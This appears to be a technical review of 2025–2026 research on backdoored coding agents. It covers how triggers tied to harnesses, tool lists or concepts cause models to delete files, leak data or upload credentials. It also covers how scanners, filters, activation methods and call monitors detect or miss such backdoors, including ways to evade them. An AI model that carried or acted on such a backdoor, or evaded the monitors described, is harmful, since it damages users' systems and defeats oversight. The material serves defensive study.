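All the poisoned recordings came from Claude Code. To see whether the backdoor depended on Claude Code, the team ran the same models in Pi and Codex without further training.

| Model | Claude Code | Pi | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 97.0% | 74.0% | 37.3% |
| 9 billion | 91.0% | 77.0% | 63.0% |

The Claude Code figures are a little higher than those in the main results, probably because they come from separate runs.

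The order is probably due to how each harness runs commands. Pi's command tool is much like Claude Code's. Codex's tool has a different name and requires the model to wrap the command differently, so the harmful call no longer looks the way it did in training. When the models did issue the call, they reproduced the command almost perfectly.

The results for single projects are less consistent. In cli-spinners, the smaller model's backdoor worked every time in Claude Code and never in the other two harnesses. In typer, the backdoor worked under Codex in 7% of runs with the smaller model and all runs with the larger. In left-pad, the larger model's backdoor worked in 60% of runs in Codex and 25% in Pi. Similar tools seem to help, but something about the combination of harness and job also matters.

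Even a 37% rate is useful to an attacker who can't choose the victim's harness. The attacker could presumably raise it by including recordings from several harnesses, an obvious step that the team did not test.

### A trigger that includes the tool list

An attacker may prefer a backdoor that works in only one harness, since fewer people will encounter it. Such a backdoor is possible because no two harnesses have quite the same list of tools.

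The team picked a tool that Claude Code offers and the other harnesses don't. Write T for the list of tools and t for that tool. The model should then respond to the keyword as follows:

f(τ(x); θ′) = π(y) if t is in T

f(τ(x); θ′) = y if t is not in T

The backdoor now requires both the keyword and the tool. To teach the model this, the team added clean recordings, some with only the keyword and some with only the tool. The team also had to stop the model from relying on other features of Claude Code, such as the order of the tools.

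| Condition | 4 billion: attack success | 4 billion: false triggers | 9 billion: attack success | 9 billion: false triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with the tool | 62.8% | 0% | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| Claude Code without the tool | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Pi | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.0% |

Removing one tool from the list switched the backdoor off completely, which makes testing harder. The team's ability tests ran in a fourth harness, as is normal for those benchmarks, where a backdoor tied to Claude Code would not have triggered even if a test project had contained the keyword. To detect such a backdoor, a company has to test the model in the harness it will use, with the same tools switched on.

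The extra condition made the backdoor less reliable. The smaller model's success rate was well below its rate with the keyword alone, and the larger model activated the backdoor in 5% of clean runs in the target harness, often enough to expose it in regular use. Tool lists also change. The version of Claude Code that produced the team's recordings had a different list from the one in its tests, and an update that renamed or removed the chosen tool would accidentally disable the backdoor.

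Here the tool list only limited where a planted keyword would work. Haryati and Zychlinski's model needed no keyword, because a tool for running commands was enough to trigger its backdoor. Syros and colleagues cite *MetaBackdoor*, a study from earlier in 2026 whose backdoor responded to the length of the input rather than to particular content. Such a trigger would suit a coding agent, since the agent's context grows with every step and short tests might never reach the required length.

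### Why other attacks needed so few examples

Syros and colleagues conclude that a reliable backdoor in a modern coding agent takes more than fine-tuning on a few poisoned recordings. Other studies appear to contradict this. Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents, and *Malice in Agentland* needed about a hundred conversations. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), by another group at Microsoft, used only 23 recordings.

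The teams disagree partly because they ran different experiments. Syros and colleagues' lower dose was about 600 recordings, so their results can't show that a hundred would fail. Their attacker controls the training, so they had no need to look for a minimum, and the study gives no threshold for someone who slips recordings into a public dataset.

The need to work on unseen projects explains more, since only those projects required the larger dose. Souly and colleagues' trigger had to produce gibberish, which is the same in any context, but a coding agent has to recognize a keyword in an unfamiliar listing or file and respond with a valid call. The customer-service backdoor did transfer from shops to airlines with 200 conversations, but its trigger was a whole paragraph and the two jobs used similar tools.

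Longer tasks probably raise the number too. Only a couple of the many turns in a coding recording teach the backdoor, and the model must still be able to do all the others. Nobody has compared short and long tasks with the same trigger and payload, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The number of examples can also be misleading, because their content matters so much. The same set of about 1,200 recordings gave a success rate of either 95% or 1% in the smaller model, depending on a few sentences of reasoning.

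The 23 recordings are used in a different kind of attack, called Lazarus, in which the attacker edits the model's parameters directly, without training, and needs the recordings only to fit the edit. A model's last layer contains thousands of neurons, small units that each push the output towards certain words, and some of them are almost never active. *Lazare, veni foras* describes rewriting seven such neurons, out of more than 12,000, in an 8-billion-parameter model for command-line work. When the trigger is in the context, these neurons become active one after another, and each forces the next piece of the attacker's command. The payload appeared in at least 98.8% of test runs with the trigger and in none without it.

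An attacker with that much control hardly needs data. But someone who can only contribute recordings or publish web pages can't use the method, so it doesn't make data poisoning any easier.

### Microsoft's warning and the evidence of real use

Microsoft published *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) on its security blog on 12 November 2026. The post discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models can lead to remote code execution, which means that an outsider runs programs on the victim's machine. Three of the five named authors, Minnich, Bullwinkel and Severi, also worked on the study by Syros and colleagues, so the post does not independently confirm that study. The post also covers attackers who poison a dataset that somebody else trains on, whereas the study's experiments dealt only with an attacker who publishes a finished model.

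Two days earlier, Microsoft had presented Lazarus to the same readers in *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026). The company has not seen attackers use the technique, according to *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) and *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* (Kobie, 2026).

Semgrep said in July that there was no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model. Together with Microsoft's statement, this suggests that such attacks are at least not common knowledge. But both statements are narrow. Microsoft's is about one technique, and Semgrep's leaves out the thousands of lesser-known fine-tuned models that people also download. Neither amounts to a search for backdoored coding models in circulation. The publicly known tampered models, such as the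 drug-development model that the security company Origin published, were made to demonstrate the risk. Syros and colleagues did not release theirs.

A real backdoor might also be hard to recognize. If an agent deleted a project or contacted a strange server, an investigator would first suspect malware or an injected instruction, and would usually be right. To trace the behavior to the model, they would have to compare that model with a clean one in the same project and harness.

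Attackers have meanwhile targeted coding agents by simpler means. StepSecurity, a software-security company, analysed an attack on 5 June 2026 in which someone used a contributor's account to add configuration files to a Microsoft project on GitHub. The files ran code automatically when a developer opened the project in an AI coding tool or an ordinary editor. Hours later, GitHub disabled 73 of Microsoft's repositories.

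*AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports that in October the company Forever Security found a file planted in a customer's downloads folder, with instructions for a coding agent to install a package already known to be malicious. Forever Security stopped the agent before any code ran but could not find out how the file had got there. In its own tests, the company used similar files to take control of both Codex and Claude Code.

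Neither attack needed a tampered model. The June attacker could already put files into a trusted project, so a backdoor would mainly have made the attack harder to notice. A meaningless keyword is much less conspicuous than a file that runs code.

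## 2025 and 2026: looking for a backdoor before the model is used

A company that wants to check a coding model before using it can examine the training data, the model's weights (the parameters that training adjusts), its behaviour in tests, or its activations (the numbers the network computes while processing a text). What it can examine depends largely on its access, because a developer who trains an agent has the data, but someone who downloads a finished model usually has only the weights.

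| Method | What the defender must have | What the defender must guess |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | The data | What a poisoned example looks like |
| Comparing weights with the base model | The weights, a clean base model and typical text | Nothing about the trigger, but an audit works only if the text contains it |
| Extracting memorized triggers | The weights | What kind of payload to look for |
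| Comparing activations with a clean model | The weights, a clean related model and ordinary prompts | The trigger's general subject, or enough subjects to include it |
| Testing behaviour | A working copy of the model | The setting that contains the trigger |

### Filters for the training data

ServiceNow's *Malice in Agentland* tested four off-the-shelf filter models, which developers use to flag harmful text. It ran them on agent recordings it had poisoned directly and on those it had obtained by misleading the teacher with injected instructions. Each cell gives the share of poisoned samples the filter caught, then the share of clean samples it wrongly flagged.

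| Filter | Direct, web | Direct, customer service | Misled teacher, web | Misled teacher, customer service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1 / 0.1% | 0.0 / 0.9% | 0.0 / 0.0% | 0.0 / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2 / 0.6% | 4.3 / 6.3% | 69.3 / 0.0% | 9.7 / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0 / 0.8% | 0.0 / 0.2% | 0.0 / 0.0% | 0.0 / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5 / 9.3% | 7.8 / 51.8% | 6.6 / 6.0% | 20.8 / 50.3% |

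Only AprielGuard did well, and only on web recordings that contained an injected instruction. It caught 3.2% of the web recordings in which a harmless-looking trigger was followed by a leak, as expected of a filter for suspicious instructions.

GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the clean customer-service conversations because they contain addresses and card details. Its detection rate there is hard to interpret because the team counted a detection only if the filter flagged the right turn. Discarding every flagged conversation would remove half of the clean data and probably about half of the poisoned conversations.

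The team thinks the injected text disabled Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard, which caught even fewer poisoned samples when it was present. The evidence is weak, because their detection rates on web data were only 0.1% and 1.0% without the text and fell to zero with it.

Even the best result leaves a lot of poison behind. The misled teacher had produced 1,242 poisoned web samples, of which AprielGuard would miss

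1,242 × (1 − 0.693) ≈ 381

The paper gives 372, the number that would remain at a detection rate of 70%. Both numbers are between 225, the smallest number of directly poisoned web samples that had any effect, and 454, which gave a success rate of 99.1%. The remaining samples could therefore still plant a backdoor, though possibly an unreliable one. The comparison is rough because the direct attack used a different trigger text.

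For customer service, the same calculation leaves 158 of 200 poisoned conversations after the best filter, more than the 100 that had been enough for a 97% success rate. The 158 is probably too high for a developer who discards whole conversations, because the calculation counts a poisoned conversation as caught only if the filter flags the right turn.

The filters judged text by whether it looked harmful, but sending data to an outside address is sometimes part of an agent's job. The team concludes that a filter has to compare each action with the user's goal and everything before it. That comparison would be at least as hard for recordings of coding agents, which routinely download packages and contact servers.

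### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

A person who downloads a fine-tuned model can't inspect its training data, but can often get the original model. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the difference between the two. For one of the network's weight matrices W, the change made by fine-tuning is

ΔW = W_tuned − W_base = Σᵢ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

The right-hand side is a singular value decomposition, which splits the change into separate parts, ordered by size. Each uᵢ is a direction in which fine-tuning pushes the layer's output, and σᵢ is the strength of that push. Fine-tuning introduced the backdoor, so one of the strongest directions should be related to it.

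The method takes the 20 strongest directions from each of two matrices in every layer, or 1,120 directions in the 28-layer Qwen 2.5 7B. The defender then runs ordinary text through the model and records how closely its activations line up with each direction, which gives a normal range for each one. The method flags any later text in which even one token falls outside any range.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested this on chat models with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests. In eight of nine setups, the method flagged 93% to 100% of responses to prompts with the trigger. In the ninth it flagged 67%, and they attribute the lower rate to trigger words that were also common in the ordinary text. False alarms stayed below 1%.

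The ServiceNow team got a very different result when it tried the method on its backdoored agents. The method caught every attack but also flagged 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and 100% of harmless web tasks, so its perfect detection rate isn't evidence that it can tell attacks from harmless tasks.

The team blames the text it used to set the normal ranges. For customer service, that text was 1,000 examples, nearly all of general tool use, but the test tasks were airline bookings. The method treated the unfamiliar subject as a sign of tampering.

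The number of examples was also far too small, judging by Zhong and Raghunathan's own analysis. Suppose the defender has run n − 1 texts and a new one comes from the same source. The chance that it sets a new high for a given direction is about 1/n, and the same goes for a new low. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about

2t / n

Guaranteeing a rate below 1% for 1,120 directions would take about 224,000 texts. With 1,000 texts, the bound is over 200%, so it guarantees nothing. The actual rate can be much lower than the bound, but the team had no reason to assume it would be.

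The web result is harder to explain. The team used 10,000 recordings from the same test websites, so the subject should have been familiar. Perhaps the recordings differed from the test tasks in format or length, but the team doesn't say which difference mattered.

Setting the normal ranges with better text can hide a backdoor if its trigger occurs naturally in that text. For example, a company that works on the Linux kernel could use kernel tasks, which should reduce false alarms. But if the model has a backdoor that responds to kernel code, those tasks will trigger it, and the method will record the resulting activations as normal. The missed trigger words in the ninth setup suggest that this can happen.

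Zhong and Raghunathan describe another use that partly avoids the problem. An auditor reads the texts at the extreme ends of each direction's range instead of waiting for an alarm. They ran a million chat transcripts through three popular models and learned what the developers had emphasized in fine-tuning, including emoji and prompts for an image generator. An auditor might find the kernel backdoor this way, but Zhong and Raghunathan point out that the method can't reveal a backdoor if the trigger never appears in the text.

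The method also depends on the base model being clean, because the subtraction removes any backdoor that both models share. Zhong and Raghunathan tried the method without a base model, and it worked perfectly on some models but barely better than chance on others. An earlier paper, *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, tried to find backdoors in code models from their weights alone and failed on all nine models.

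### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, a Microsoft team published a scanner that needs neither a base model nor any training data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, rely on the fact that language models memorize some of their training examples. They found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. The scanner works in four steps:

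1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message. The model continues by making up a message, which is often a memorized training example with the trigger in it. The scanner does this 510 times with different settings.
2. It groups similar outputs and extracts strings of text that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into pieces of two, five or ten tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores the model's reaction.
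4. It takes the ten most suspicious pieces and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step combines three signals. For a candidate piece x, averaged over the prompts p, it is

L(x) = mean[γ·L_attention(x, p) + δ·L_entropy(x, p) + ζ·L_divergence(x, p)]

where γ, δ and ζ are weights and a low score is suspicious. The first term measures how much attention the rest of the prompt pays to the candidate. In a backdoored model, the tokens of a trigger mostly attend to one another, and the rest of the prompt largely ignores them. The second measures how unpredictable the output is, because a trigger that forces one fixed response makes it much more predictable. The third measures how likely the model's normal answer still is once the candidate is in the prompt.

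The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, though other models needed more of the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful response.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Two came from a public site, and the team made the rest.

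| Models | Trigger | Payload | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 backdoored | A fixed string | The same hostile sentence | 36 detected (87.8%) |
| 6 backdoored | A phrase giving the year | Insecure code | 5 detected |
| 13 clean | None | None | 0 false alarms |

The test included only 13 clean models, so the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21% (at 95% confidence). One clean model came close to the threshold because a stray phrase about training in biology made its answers unusually alike.

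The zero also applies only to the check for fixed responses. For insecure code, the scanner instead checks whether a candidate at least doubles the rate of flaws that the code scanner CodeQL finds. The team reports no tests of this check on clean models. In one of the five successes, the candidate was a fragment of a database call that looked nothing like the real trigger. The team believes it was an accidental substitute for the trigger. That may be right, but a clean model might also write more database flaws after reading a fragment like that.

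The scanner's use of two checks weakens the claim that it needs no knowledge of the payload. The first three steps mostly work without that knowledge, although the team weighted the signals differently for the two payloads. The last step requires someone to decide what counts as a suspicious change. A version for coding agents would need a third check for unexpected tool calls.

Microsoft lists further limits in a blog post. The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't examine a model available only as an online service, and it works best when the payload is a fixed response. The company recommends using it alongside other defences. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an outside assessment, calls the scanner a significant advance but says it can't certify a large frontier model and doesn't inspect an agent's memory or harness.

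The test models were also unusually easy to catch because about half of their fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, giving them many chances to memorize it. An attacker who slips a hundred recordings into a large dataset leaves much less to find, and the team did not measure how much the detection rate falls when fewer examples contain the trigger.

### A trigger that is a concept

The paper's stated focus is fixed triggers. Backdoors that respond to ordinary features of a project can be much harder for the scanner to find, because its second step looks for recurring strings.

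Mada's backdoor added a marker line to repairs of Linux kernel code. The scanner might well get the model to repeat some of its training examples, but those examples came from many different files, and the string they had most in common was the marker line. The scanner would then probably report this payload as the trigger, as it did in three of its five misses on fixed strings. A person who read the leaked examples might still notice that the marker appeared only in kernel code. A formatting trigger would leave even less to find, since line breaks and spacing occur throughout the file.

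The attention signal may also fail. It depends on the trigger being distinct from the rest of the prompt, but kernel code is what the model has to read to do its task.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried Microsoft's method on a backdoor they had trained and found only weak evidence that the model had memorized the poisoned examples. Their backdoors respond to subjects rather than fixed strings, and models may leak less of the poisoned data when the trigger is a concept. But only about 5% of the training examples had the trigger, and this lower share could also explain the weak evidence.

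Agent backdoors pose other problems for the scanner even when the trigger is a fixed keyword. Syros and colleagues put their trigger in tool results, which the model sees during training only as context. Because the model is never trained to generate the keyword, it may be less likely to repeat it. The scanner also tests candidate keywords with simple questions and no tools, so a backdoor that requires a certain tool would not activate even if the scanner had found the right keyword.

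Three of the scanner's developers also worked on the study by Syros and colleagues. The study reports no attempt to scan the backdoored agents, though that would be the obvious next experiment.

### Reading the model's activations

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found that simple classifiers applied to a model's activations could detect when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. Zhong and Raghunathan later tried similar classifiers on one of their chat models. The classifiers separated harmful requests from harmless ones but could not reliably separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it.

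Haselhorst and colleagues published a more general method in September 2026. The defender takes a clean model related to the suspect one and trains it to imitate the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Write hₗ for the activations at layer l, measured at the last token of the prompt. The training minimizes the average over prompts x of

Σₗ ‖hₗ(x; imitator) − hₗ(x; suspect)‖²

The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the imitator learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The defender then runs a wider range of prompts through both models and looks for any to which they still respond differently.

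The team's main example was a model that quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. They compared 518 groups of ten prompts, and the group with the largest disagreement was about Harry Potter in general. These prompts did not set off the backdoor, but they would have pointed an auditor to the right topic, which is an advantage over methods that need the trigger itself.

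The tests covered eight backdoored models, including several made by other researchers, and the prompts that contained the trigger stood out in all of them. A defender who doesn't know the trigger won't have those prompts, so a fairer test is whether related groups of prompts rank near the top. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the rankings for the eight models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for a random order.

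The method is weakest when the trigger is an arbitrary string, which is the case Microsoft's scanner handles best. Unlike a subject, such a string has nothing related to it that a defender could try instead. The two methods could therefore complement each other.

The test somewhat favoured the method. A language model wrote the 518 groups without knowing about the backdoors, but the team had asked for a few groups close to the triggers. All the models tested had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and none was a reasoning model or a coding agent. In an agent, the cue may also appear only after several tool calls, so the defender would have to score whole recordings, not just the opening request.

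An attacker can also train a backdoor to evade this method by penalizing differences from a clean model. The team reports that this penalty badly damages the backdoor. At the mildest setting of one version of the penalty, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, and the group that revealed it fell from first to 31st in the ranking. An auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed it. The backdoor also activated on 8% of the prompts that should not have triggered it, so it would have been easier to discover in other ways. The team tested this on only one backdoor.

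Honest fine-tuning could cause false alarms. If a developer openly trains a model to repair kernel code, its activations on kernel code should differ from a general model's even without a backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues had a similar problem with a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Prompts about grading ranked first, but the researchers could not tell how much of the signal came from the cheating and how much came simply from training on graded tasks. A high rank therefore justifies further testing but does not prove tampering.

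Other methods assume the defender knows more about the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features, on models that switched languages after a trigger. The features distinguished prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly, but the researchers already knew the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for concept triggers knowing only the payload. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A reliable method of this kind would be useful, because a defender might be able to guess a payload such as contacting an outside server.

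### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

The chance of finding a backdoor by testing depends mostly on whether the tests contain the trigger. Let q be the share of tests in which the model reads the trigger, and s the attack success rate. If the tests are independent, the chance of seeing the payload at least once in n tests is

1 − (1 − qs)ⁿ

A benchmark of Python tasks never triggers a backdoor like Mada's, so running more of the same tests doesn't help. If one test in 10,000 contained the trigger and the backdoor worked 90% of the time when triggered, a tester would need about 33,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

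Guessing at random can also fail. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by zxsimon, describes a public contest to find the backdoors in three models with 671 billion parameters each. Contestants had the complete weights and could also query the models. zxsimon and a friend first used an automated assistant to send the models a wide variety of prompts, but this did not work.

Even a benchmark that contained the trigger could miss the payload, because benchmarks usually score only the finished work. An agent that fixes a bug and also leaks the user's commands would get a full score. To catch this, the tester has to record what the agent does, including the commands it runs, the servers it contacts and any files it changes outside the project.

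### Testing on the intended project

A company that tests the model on its own code can make q much larger. If the trigger is a natural feature of the whole project, every test contains it. Nine runs would then give a 96% chance of seeing the backdoor at least once, even if it works only 30% of the time.

Mada argues that reading outputs can't catch a backdoor and that defenders have to read activations instead. The kernel experiment doesn't quite support this, since the marker line would have been visible in the output of any one of the kernel repairs. Mada is right that reading outputs would miss the backdoor in tests on other code, but the post doesn't test whether reading activations would catch it.

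The test harness also has to match the one used in deployment, because a backdoor like Syros and colleagues' can depend on a single tool. A company that tests with fewer tools, perhaps for safety, could unknowingly prevent such a backdoor from activating. It is safer to keep the full tool list and run the agent in an isolated copy of the working environment, with fake credentials.

The tester can also change one feature at a time. If the agent contacts a strange server, rerunning the task with an earlier date, a renamed folder or reformatted code may show which feature triggered the behavior.

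Subtle payloads take far more runs to detect. If a clean model leaves a certain security flaw in 10% of its work and a backdoored one leaves it in 30%, a tester would need about 60 runs of each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The tester would also have to know which flaw to count. Mada's marker and the deleted files in Syros and colleagues' study were much easier to recognize. Neither study asked testers who didn't know the trigger to find the backdoor.

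Testing the model on the intended project also offers little protection against a keyword that an attacker plants later, because the model can pass every test before the trigger is added to a file.

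## 2025 and 2026: removing a backdoor or stopping the action it causes

A company that suspects a model has a backdoor but can't find a trigger can still try to remove the backdoor with further training. It can also leave the model unchanged and try to block harmful tool calls before the harness runs them.

### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

Ordinary clean fine-tuning failed against agent backdoors in the tests of 2024 and 2025. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a backdoored database agent on 3,000 ordinary chat conversations, and the attack still worked 93% of the time.

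In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues at ServiceNow tested a stranger method. Call the attacker's unknown backdoor A. The defender deliberately plants another backdoor, B, with a known trigger and payload, and then removes B in the hope that A will go with it:

1. The defender fine-tunes the suspect model on recordings in which B's trigger leads to B's payload, mixed with an equal number of ordinary recordings.
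2. The defender fine-tunes it again on recordings in which B's trigger appears and the agent behaves properly.

The team used one model, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B, on simulated banking, office and household tasks. The triggers were the user's location or network address in the standing instructions, or the language or formality of the user's message. Payloads included transferring money and deleting a folder. A and B always had different triggers and payloads, because a real defender wouldn't know A's.

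Planting B was enough to erase A in about half of the cases. The table covers the 100 pairs in which B took hold.

| Effect of planting B | Pairs |
|---|---|
| A erased | 56 |
| A's trigger still recognized, but A's payload gone ("rerouted") | 19 |
| A partly survived | 10 |
| A survived | 15 |

B failed to take hold in another 15 attempts, so the 56 successes are 49% of all 115 attempts, although the paper's abstract gives 56% for the same total.

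A defender who stopped at this point could make things worse. In 8 of the 19 rerouted pairs, A's trigger now set off B's payload at least half the time, so the attacker's trigger would cause a harmful action that the defender had taught the model.

Removing B left A's success rate below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. This happened in 21 of 22 runs when the defender trained the model simply to continue the user's task, and in 14 of 18 when the model had to announce B's trigger and decline to act on it. The team notes that the runs lean towards cases in which A was already not persisting, so 35 of 40 may overstate how well the method works. B itself disappeared in 37 runs and still succeeded 1% or 2% of the time in the other three.

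The treatment did little harm to the agent's ordinary work. Training the agent to continue the task lowered its task success by about 4 percentage points, although the untouched model completed only 50% to 69% of its tasks.

### Why this may work when clean data does not

Unlike clean recordings, the recordings that remove B contain a trigger and show an agent that sees it and keeps working. If both backdoors use the same internal route from noticing a special cue to abandoning normal behaviour, blocking that route for B also blocks it for A.

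Some of the results fit this explanation. When A and B had the same kind of trigger, such as two cities or two languages, planting B never left A fully intact. The team also found traces of A's trigger in the middle layers of one treated model, although the model now behaved normally. The training seems to have broken the link between detecting the trigger and acting on it.

But the team's backdoors may have been unusually easy to remove together because they were so similar. Each made the model write a fixed announcement when it noticed the trigger, and backdoors with the same kind of trigger shared an announcement. A real attacker's backdoor might be less similar to the defender's. However, it might also need the model to write such an announcement, since Syros and colleagues found that their own attack mostly failed without one.

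The amount of training could also explain the result. The defender used training steps as large as the attacker's, on the same kinds of task. The ServiceNow team's 2025 test of clean fine-tuning had used much smaller steps. Equally heavy training on clean recordings alone might have erased A as often, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

An attacker could also make A more durable by training versions of it on recordings from different teacher models and keeping the one that survives best. The team retrained five backdoors that had survived especially well, using recordings from a different teacher. The new versions worked just as well at first, but planting B erased four of the five.

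Installing several backdoors helped the attacker too. When a model had two to four backdoors, planting B erased only 36% of them, although removing B afterwards erased 19 of the 21 that the team followed up. Even when the defender knew one of the attacker's triggers and trained against it directly, another backdoor still worked at least 5% of the time in 8 of 60 tests, and one that transferred money worked every time.

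For coding agents, the largest gap is that nobody has tried the method on a trigger in a file name, a code comment or a search result. Every trigger tested was in the standing instructions or the user's message. A defender also can't directly check that the method worked, because testing for backdoor A requires its trigger, which the defender doesn't have.

### An agent that checks its own work

Li and colleagues' defence, ReAgent, leaves the backdoor in place and looks for its effects. It relies on a backdoored agent doing something that doesn't fit either its own plan or the user's request. Let I be the request, and let Tᵢ and Aᵢ be the agent's written thought and its action at step i. The agent's own model makes two checks:

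- **At each step:** does the action Aᵢ match the thought Tᵢ?
- **At the end:** the model reads the thoughts T₁, …, Tₙ and reconstructs the request I′ that they seem to serve. Does I′ match I?

This makes the payload hard to hide. A payload that appears only in the action contradicts the thought, and one that also appears in the thought should show up in the reconstructed request.

Li and colleagues tested the defence on backdoored versions of GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Each range in the table covers the three models.

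| Task and payload | Missed, payload in thought and action | Missed, payload in action only | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell work: also delete text files | 24–30% | 24–47% | 3–6% |
| Database work: also delete rows | 4–10% | 2–33% | 5–10% |
| Shopping: always buy Adidas | 12–37% | 10–48% | 12–24% |

An existing method that compares several answers from the same model missed between 52% and 94% of the attacks. ReAgent is clearly better, but it still misses too many attacks to be a coding agent's only protection.

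The shell task is the closest to a coding agent's work. The agent issued the right command with a deletion added to the end. Its thought accurately described the right command, so most of the action matched the thought, and the checker had to notice the extra part. When the thought left out the deletion, the two weaker checkers missed it nearly half the time. A checker based on GPT-4o missed only 12% of attacks on the shell task, so better models may make better checkers.

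Li and colleagues name payloads that fit the request as the main weakness. For example, buying Adidas is a reasonable response to a request for sneakers. Similarly, a coding agent that has to install a library could install the attacker's version, and its thoughts and actions would agree throughout.

The check at the end also runs too late to stop the agent from deleting a file. Only the step-by-step check can prevent harm, and only if the harness waits for its result before running the action.

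Li and colleagues assume that the model doing the checking can still analyse its own behaviour properly, even though the attacker trained it. An attacker who expected this defence could train the model to approve the payload, so a model's written reasoning is not a reliable way to detect a backdoor.

### A separate model as judge

A judge that the attacker didn't train avoids that last problem. In *Malice in Agentland*, the ServiceNow team asked three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 to spot the leaks by its backdoored agents as they worked.

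| Judge | Web: leaks caught | Web: false alarms | Customer service: leaks caught | Customer service: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 89.1% | 0% | 87.5% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 89.2% |
| GPT-5 | 29.1% | 0% | 23.1% | 34.3% |

The team's explanation is that whether an action is suspicious depends on the agent's job. A web agent mostly clicks and types, so a call that sends the user's goal to an outside server is unusual. A customer-service agent routinely looks up personal details and passes them to tools, so to recognize a leak, the judge needs information about what the customer asked for and which tools should receive the data.

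That probably explains most of the false alarms, but it doesn't explain why GPT-5 caught only 29% of the web leaks while the smaller GPT-5 mini caught them all. The customer-service figures are also rough, because they come from 25 airline tasks that the team ran three times each.

Coding agents resemble the customer-service agents in this respect, since they download packages and contact servers as part of the job.

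### Catching the call before it runs

Pallakonda and colleagues had much better results with a monitor for their own date-triggered backdoor, which uploads the user's credentials. The monitor has two stages:

1. A very small classifier reads each tool call by itself and labels it safe, warning or critical. This takes about 4 milliseconds.
2. If the label is critical, a language model reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the call.

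The team tested it on 10,007 shell commands from its training conversations.

| Monitor | Payloads caught | False alarms per harmless call | Average delay per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| With a 2-billion-parameter judge | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| With GPT-5 nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
| With a 0.8-billion-parameter judge | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

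The classifier flags calls as dangerous, and the judge clears the flagged calls that are harmless. A weak judge can also clear dangerous ones, as the smallest judge did with two real payloads.

In this test, 42.9% of calls went to the judge, but the published rates imply that nearly a third of the test calls were payloads. In ordinary work, where almost every call is harmless, only about 16% would reach the judge, and the average delay would be shorter.

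The perfect detection rate is limited evidence because every payload was the same command in a different conversation. The classifier had not seen that command in training, which strengthens the result, but uploading credentials to an outside server is suspicious in almost any programming task. The result doesn't show how the monitor would handle an attacker's library with an innocent name, or a small change to a settings file.

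It still makes sense for the monitor to check the agent's calls, because the agent's replies did not mention the theft. In 95% to 97% of triggered runs, the agent made the harmful call alongside the one the user needed.

Pallakonda and colleagues also found two ways to detect the backdoor before use. One is to raise the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. At a very high temperature, the backdoored models produced the payload on 2% to 4% of prompts that lacked the trigger, while cleanly trained models never did in 12,000 attempts. At a 3% rate, a hundred independent prompts would give about a 95% chance of seeing the payload. A tester would still have to recognize it, whereas the team already knew which command to search for.

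The other method compares how far fine-tuning has moved a model's weights. For the smaller model, the largest shift in the backdoored version was 2.2 times that in a cleanly trained version. For the larger model, it was about 1.5 times. The defender needs to train the clean version with the same recipe, which a public model library might manage but an ordinary user could not. A publisher could also misstate the recipe.

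### How false alarms add up over 100 actions

A false-alarm rate of 1.73% sounds low, but it applies to each call, and a coding agent can make a hundred calls in one job. If all 100 are harmless, the expected number of false alarms is

100 × 0.0173 = 1.73

If the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0173)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 83%

A harness that stopped at every alarm would therefore interrupt about five out of six harmless jobs, or about half with GPT-5 nano as the judge. Keeping that share to 5% would require a false-alarm rate of at most about one in 2,000 calls. In practice, false alarms probably cluster, since a job that needs one unusual command often needs several, so fewer jobs would have an alarm than these estimates imply, but some would have many.

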